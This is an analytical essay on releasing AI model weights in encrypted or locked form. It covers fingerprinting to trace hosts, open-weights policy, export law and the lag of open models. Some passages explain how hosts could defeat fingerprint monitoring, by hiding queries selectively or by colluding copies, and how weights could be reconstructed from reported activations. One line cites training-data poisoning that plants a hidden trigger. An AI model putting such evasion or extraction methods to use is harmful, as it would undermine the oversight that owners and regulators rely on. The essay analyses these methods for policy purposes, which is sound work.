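Each fingerprint works only once, because the test may reveal it to the host, who can then train it out, so a model needs many. Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), in *Training AI to be Loyal*, claim that an improved method can embed tens of thousands. The method starts each secret answer with a word whose probability is slightly too low for the model to choose it. This makes the answer distinctive, but learning it disturbs the model less than learning a random answer would. All three also worked on the original OML paper and list Sentient as their affiliation, so their claim is not independent confirmation.

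### What survives on a host's server

Hosts often fine-tune a model for their customers, with no intention of cheating. Cheng and colleagues simulated this by training the fingerprinted models for three passes over 50,000 instruction-following examples.

| Fingerprints embedded | Still working after fine-tuning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
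| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

Starting with eight times as many fingerprints leaves only 1.6 times as many after ordinary fine-tuning. According to Oh and colleagues, about 4,000 survived with their method, compared with fewer than 100 for randomly paired English phrases. A host that deliberately tries to remove fingerprints has more options than fine-tuning, although it does not know which prompts to target.

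The instructions that a host adds to each prompt can hide a model's fingerprints. With ten different sets of instructions, the base Mistral model gave the secret answer that identifies it only 62% of the time. Training the fingerprints together with sample instructions raised this to 99% but lowered the model's average test score from 0.55 to 0.46. A gentler setting gave 94% and a score of 0.50. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral improved from 47% to 98% with no drop in its test score.

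### The chance of being caught

Suppose a host fails to report a fraction α of its queries, chosen at random, and the provers send *n* secret prompts that all still work. Each one has a chance of 1 − α of falling among the reported queries, where it proves nothing. The chance that the host escapes is

(1 − α)ⁿ.

| Share of use hidden | Chance of escape, 100 probes | Chance of escape, 712 probes |
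|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 49% |
| 10 queries in a million | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Probes backed by a deposit can work well for billing. If a host saves $10,000 by hiding 1% of its use and faces 100 probes, it has a 63% chance of losing its deposit. A deposit above about $15,800 ($10,000 ÷ 0.634) would therefore make cheating unprofitable on average. An owner can probably tolerate losing 0.1% of its fees.

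But a host could choose which queries to hide instead of hiding them at random. It could report every query from new accounts, which it expects provers to use, and hide half of the queries from customers it has served for years. Provers would then find no unreported queries, however many prompts they sent, unless their accounts were just as old.

A more basic limitation for safety is that the scheme detects unreported use, while a harmful query may be fully reported and paid for. Cheng and colleagues claim "accountable loyalty" for OML 1.0 in their main text, but acknowledge in an appendix that the protocol does not address loyalty, their word for enforcement of the owner's rules. The platform could refuse permission for dangerous queries if hosts sent it the readable text. But a dishonest host could answer those few queries anyway and report all the rest, including every innocent-looking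 probe, so the platform would have no chance of catching it.

Tracing cannot detect private use, because provers can test only a service that accepts their questions. Neither a person running the model at home nor a state laboratory offers such a service. Anyone who works from a leaked copy has signed no licence and deposited no money.

Fingerprints can still help to trace a leak. If each host's copy contains different fingerprints and a leaked copy turns up behind a public service, its secret answers point to the host it came from. An encrypted file with a shared key lacks this kind of mark in the weights.

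### Hosts that compare copies

Two hosts with differently marked copies can cooperate to avoid being traced. They send each query to both models and answer only if the replies agree. Each secret prompt triggers its secret answer in only one copy, so the hosts never return that answer. This at least doubles the computing they need.

Cheng and colleagues respond by sharing fingerprints among copies. Against two colluding hosts, the owner divides all hosts into three groups and makes three fingerprints. Each fingerprint is withheld from a different group and put into every other copy. The two colluders can belong to at most two groups, so at least one group has no colluder. Both colluders' copies contain the fingerprint withheld from that group, so both return the secret answer. The owner can then rule out that group and divide the remaining hosts again.

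The owner has to embed all the fingerprints before it knows whom to suspect, which increases the number it needs. For up to *K* colluders among *N* hosts and a permitted failure rate δ, the number grows in proportion to

(*K*² log *N* + *K*⁴ log *K*) × log(1/δ).

With 1,000 hosts, a failure rate of 1% and a constant of 1 (the paper gives no value), two colluders require about 180 fingerprints and ten require about 109,000. The model that Cheng and colleagues tested can hold 180 fingerprints but not 109,000. If colluders can give any answer when their copies disagree, the paper's formula requires more than 11 million fingerprints for two colluders.

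### Licences from a government

Unlike the licences above, an export licence is granted by a government. A company that needs one breaks the law if it sends the goods without it, whether or not anyone owns a copyright or has signed a contract. Violating US export controls can lead to 20 years in prison.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the first export rule for AI model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights, because the department judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each more powerful open model would have narrowed the controls. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce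 it.

The rule left open how to treat an encrypted release, which is neither closed nor published in the ordinary sense. US export regulations count technology as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. A file that anybody may copy but only key holders can read would probably not qualify. Under the same regulations, someone who knowingly hands over a password or decryption key that gives access to controlled technology needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself. If the rule were revived, the developer of a powerful encrypted model might therefore have to check export law every time its broker released a key abroad, while a competitor who published readable weights would need no licence.

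In 2024, NTIA considered whether the government should restrict open weights, monitor risks and build the capacity to respond, or accept or actively promote openness. The possible restrictions included export controls, a ban on publication, staged release and official approval of a model's licence before its weights come out. NTIA recommended monitoring. It warned that restrictions would slow research and achieve little if other countries did not adopt them. Several organisations told the agency that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, but legal scholars dispute this.

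By the summer of 2026 the debate had turned to Chinese models. Straight Arrow reported that the Trump administration had discussed barring American companies from using them, and that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. Both measures would restrict who may have a model, but wouldn't control what an American company does with a copy of GLM 5.2 it already has.

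## What an encrypted release costs in openness and what it changes

US export rules would probably not treat an encrypted model as published, and most definitions of open weights would exclude it too. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft hosts for a large group of technology companies, describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Anyone may be able to download an encrypted file, but people without the key can't do the rest. NTIA uses a looser test, which counts weights as widely available if the public can download them. An encrypted model would pass only if the encrypted numbers count as the weights, which the agency probably did not intend.

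Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* places open source at the opposite end of a spectrum from closed models. Under the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition, people must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. An encrypted release cannot meet that definition because its key broker exists to require that permission.

### Free to run, closed to read

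Cheng and colleagues still call their locked models open-access, because anyone may run them locally, like a compiled program. Unlike a hosted service, a locally run model lets users keep their data on their own machines, and its owner cannot quietly replace it with a different one.

They also say that a model, once distributed, becomes independent of its creators. The file is independent, but each use needs a token from the owner. If the owner's server shuts down, the user still has the unchanged file, but it no longer gives good answers.

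The comparison with compiled programs also weakens the case for calling encrypted models open. Companies have given away compiled programs as freeware for decades. Programmers don't count these as open source because nobody outside the company can read or change the source code. Most freeware at least runs without needing its maker's permission each time.

A licence can restrict the use of an open-weight model without encrypting its weights. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, some companies that offer Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Anyone who has the file can still read and change the weights, so Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with conditions. An encrypted model is better described as a closed model that people can run locally.

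### What users would keep

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several benefits of open weights. Users can host the model privately, adapt it, pay only for computing, and rely on a version that the provider cannot change or withdraw. The table shows how three kinds of lock affect these and some related benefits.

| What users want | Encrypted file, for approved users | Attested hardware | Locked capability in a public file |
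|---|---|---|---|
| To work offline | Yes | Until the key expires | Yes |
| To keep data private | Yes | Yes, unless the software sends reports | Yes |
| To keep one version for years | Yes | Only while the developer renews the key | Yes |
| To inspect the weights | Yes | No | Yes, except the locked or withheld part |
| To modify the model | Yes | Only as the approved software allows | Yes |
| To choose a host | Any host they trust with the key | Only hosts the developer approves | Yes |

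Users lose the most when a release requires attested hardware. A developer that can withdraw a dangerous version can also withdraw one that a hospital has spent a year testing, so it cannot keep that power and also guarantee that a version will stay available.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that when any company with servers can offer a model, competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing. In tests by AISI, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on the developers' own advertised prices, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from competition between hosts. The developer of an encrypted model could prevent that competition by giving keys to a single host, and could then set whatever price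 it liked.

Being able to modify a model matters to many people. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A protected workload could let a customer train an adapter, but the customer could not publish the result for others to improve, because the underlying weights would still be encrypted.

### Research that needs the weights

Some safety research is impossible without white-box access, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team. File encryption can still allow this research, because an approved laboratory ends up with ordinary weights. Özcan and colleagues expect a similar arrangement for the most advanced models, in which only verified users can get the weights, and only for approved purposes. The weak point is the approval process, because a developer that chooses its own examiners may leave out the ones most likely to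 embarrass it.

Studying a model's internals is harder on attested hardware. The developer could approve an analysis program that runs beside the model and reports some of its intermediate values, but those values can reveal the weights. If the program reports a weight matrix's inputs and outputs, each token of text gives one input-output pair. A matrix with 4,096 inputs can in principle be worked out from 4,096 independent pairs, or roughly 3,000 words of text. Rounding and repetitive text would raise that number, though probably not enough to stop someone from recovering the weights. The program could report only summaries, but researchers often don't know in advance what they need to look at.

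Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring large laboratories to release small "analog" models, trained in a similar way to their biggest private models and distilled from them. Outside researchers could study the internals of these small models freely while the large model stayed closed or encrypted. This would help them develop methods and study faults that appear in models of every size. It would help much less with studying abilities that only the large model has, and those abilities are the main reason for restricting access to a model.

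### The July 2026 letter

The argument over open weights intensified in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter on 24 July in his first post on X. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face among the first signatories, with Google, OpenAI and SpaceX joining later. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts the total at 235 signatories by 2 August.

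OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as sharing a position opposed to that of open-model advocates. It also reported the charge by Trump administration adviser David Sacks and others that safety rules for open models could protect the largest companies from competition. By 29 July, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only frontier AI laboratory that had declined to sign.

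The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still argues against banning open weights, because they spread access, strengthen competition, free customers from relying on one supplier and let many people look for faults. An encrypted release would preserve some of that access, but it would do little for competition among hosts and nothing to free customers from the supplier. Only people the developer had approved could look for faults. The letter also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and a key broker would add another.

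### Anthropic's reasons for not signing

Three days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a blog post that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with the letter's points about access and customer control. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

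He disagreed with the letter's claims about safety. He doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that it helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take several years even in the best case.

Amodei thinks open weights are riskier because guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can monitor use or withdraw the model. An encrypted release is supposed to fix these problems. He doesn't suggest one, though he mentions Anthropic's work with AE Studio on removable modules. His proposal would still give regulators a reasonable way to decide when a lock is justified, because a model would be tested first and left unlocked if it had no dangerous capability. Anthropic sells access to closed models and gains if its open rivals face more scrutiny. That is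 a reason to want independent testers, but it doesn't make the argument about biology wrong.

### Releases on a schedule

The Manhattan Institute worries instead that China has become the main supplier of open models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The institute says American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so developers cannot plan around them. It adds that the leading laboratories withhold even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

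Those laboratories also want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. The institute proposes requiring any laboratory that claims this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to compete with Chinese ones, be safe to publish and pose no threat to the company's trade secrets. The institute believes that such models exist but admits that the range of such models may be narrow.

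Even if encryption widened that range by letting a company release a stronger model, the encrypted model would be a poor substitute by the institute's own standards, because it would not bring the competition among hosts that the proposal is meant to create.

Others favour more gradual arrangements. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for sharing more capable models under suitable conditions and restricting those that pose a credible threat. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends staged releases, support for defenders, and research into whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. A developer could carry out a staged release by distributing an encrypted file and giving keys to more recipients over time.

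### Nineteen days without a model

A remote key lets someone, possibly a government, cut users off. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department shut down worldwide access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about cyber risk. GLM-5.2 came out the next day. Shivam reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Both models were hosted, but the department could also tell a key broker to stop releasing keys.

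The effect on a customer would have depended on how long the keys lasted. With 30-day keys that the software renews daily, an online customer would have held a key valid until about 11 July and noticed nothing. With seven-day keys, the model would have stopped around 19 June and stayed off for 12 days. If each prompt needed a token, the model would have stopped immediately. Users of GLM-5.2 did not face this risk. Keys that last longer protect customers from a mistaken order, but they delay the effect of a justified order by the same amount of time.

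Developers could divide control of the decryption key among several holders. A standard technique called secret sharing splits a key into, say, five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. If organisations in five countries each held one share and sent it only to attested hardware, no single government could cut a customer off, because the other four organisations could still supply enough shares. Withdrawing a dangerous model would require three organisations to withhold their shares. Theft would also be harder. If each organisation had an independent 5% chance of a break-in, thieves would have only about a 0.1% chance of obtaining at least three shares. These protections would work only if the developer destroyed its own copy of the full key.

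### Buyers who cannot send their data abroad

Cheng and colleagues expect banks, government agencies and hospitals to want protected models for their confidential data. There is little public evidence about whether governments would accept the terms.

Today, a defence ministry with secret files may have to choose between an open model, which it will always control, and no model at all. An encrypted model would be more capable than the open one, though it would depend on a foreign company for its key. The ministry could limit this risk by keeping a good open model in reserve. Its staff would have to test the reserve model regularly, but if the company stopped supplying the key, the ministry would fall back several months in capability instead of losing its system altogether.

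The ministry would also have to trust weights it cannot inspect. The Manhattan Institute cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents planted a hidden trigger in a language model, and it doubts that anyone can verify that an open model has no such triggers. White-box access therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but without it the ministry would lose one of the few ways to look for them. Some governments might accept encrypted weights from a close ally, but they seem less likely to accept them from a rival.

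### How far behind open models are

An encrypted release can prevent only misuse that people could not already carry out with openly available weights. How much misuse it can prevent depends on how far the locked model is ahead of the best open one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average lag from January to May 2026 at four months. It combines many benchmarks into an index. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher raises the average lag to six months.

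The gap in points also suggests a lag of more than four months. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI adds that its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind.

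AISI found in July that, on 70 separate cyberattack tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, though this result comes from a small set of simulated networks with no active defenders. AISI also warns that its figures cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the unusually large gains in capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

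Later figures are at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Measurement | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | January to May | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
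| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | About 8 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | July | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | July | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October | 6 to 7 months |

Six months seems a fair working figure for a frontier model. Applying it to biology would require separate tests, and AISI says its results cover only cyber capabilities.

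### What six months are worth

Suppose 50 groups a month would use a new frontier model for serious attacks if they could, and an encrypted release stops 40 of them. If the model keeps its lead over unlocked open-weight models for six months, encryption stops 240 groups. If someone leaks the weights after two months, it stops only 80. It also stops 80 if the company offers the model only as a hosted service for the first four months and then releases it encrypted, because only two months of the lead are left. A developer whose model is no better than GLM-5.3 gains nothing by locking it, since attackers can use GLM-5.3 instead.

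Open models can already do considerable harm, and encrypting newer models would not prevent it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet been sent to users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Many of the 240 groups would only have to wait, so the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. A software company can find and repair many flaws in six months, especially if it gets the locked model before attackers get an open equivalent. If Amodei is right that defences against an engineered virus take years, six months would cover only a small part of the work. Controls outside the model don't expire when an open equivalent appears. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to suppliers of synthetic biology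 services and fertiliser, who can check their customers whichever model those customers have used.

The lead might last longer if other developers also held back their most dangerous models, which DeepSeek has now said it may do. But the lead would end for all of them if even one developer published an equally capable model.

Once an open model is just as dangerous as the encrypted one, encryption still has all its drawbacks but hardly any benefit. A developer could therefore promise to publish the key when independent testers find such a model. Customers would know that their dependence was temporary, and researchers would eventually get the weights. The testers would need to compare the two models on each danger separately, because an open model can catch up in hacking while remaining well behind in virology, and nobody can take back a published key.

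### Two comparisons

An encrypted release can widen or narrow access, depending on what the developer would have done otherwise. Compared with a fully open release, it narrows access by taking away inspection and modification, among other things, in return for some months of protection. If the developer would otherwise have offered only a hosted service, an encrypted release widens access by letting a hospital or ministry run the model on its own server.

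The second comparison fits a growing number of companies. Epoch AI's list classes Meta's Llama 2 as open-weight but Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as API-only. It also classes Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as API-only, although Alibaba has published many open models. An encrypted release of Muse Spark or Qwen 3.6 Plus would give users more access than they have now.

An encrypted release would also give attackers more than they have now. The developer would lose most of its monitoring and would have to trust the hardware to protect the weights. Distillation would also be harder to notice. Shivam reports that Anthropic alleges operators linked to Alibaba used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. Alibaba denies this. At 500 tokens per answer, four customer-owned servers producing 1,000 tokens a second each could generate as many answers in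 the same time, and Anthropic might never find out.

An encrypted release from Z.AI should be compared with an open release, because Z.AI publishes its best models. The same may become true of other companies if locks work well. A developer might encrypt a model that has passed every safety test so that it can charge for each key, and describe the decision as caution. If encrypted releases counted towards the Manhattan Institute's schedule, a laboratory could meet its obligations without publishing any weights that outsiders could read. A rule that allowed locks only for models that had failed an independent test would prevent this, but it would need testers who could say no to the laboratories.
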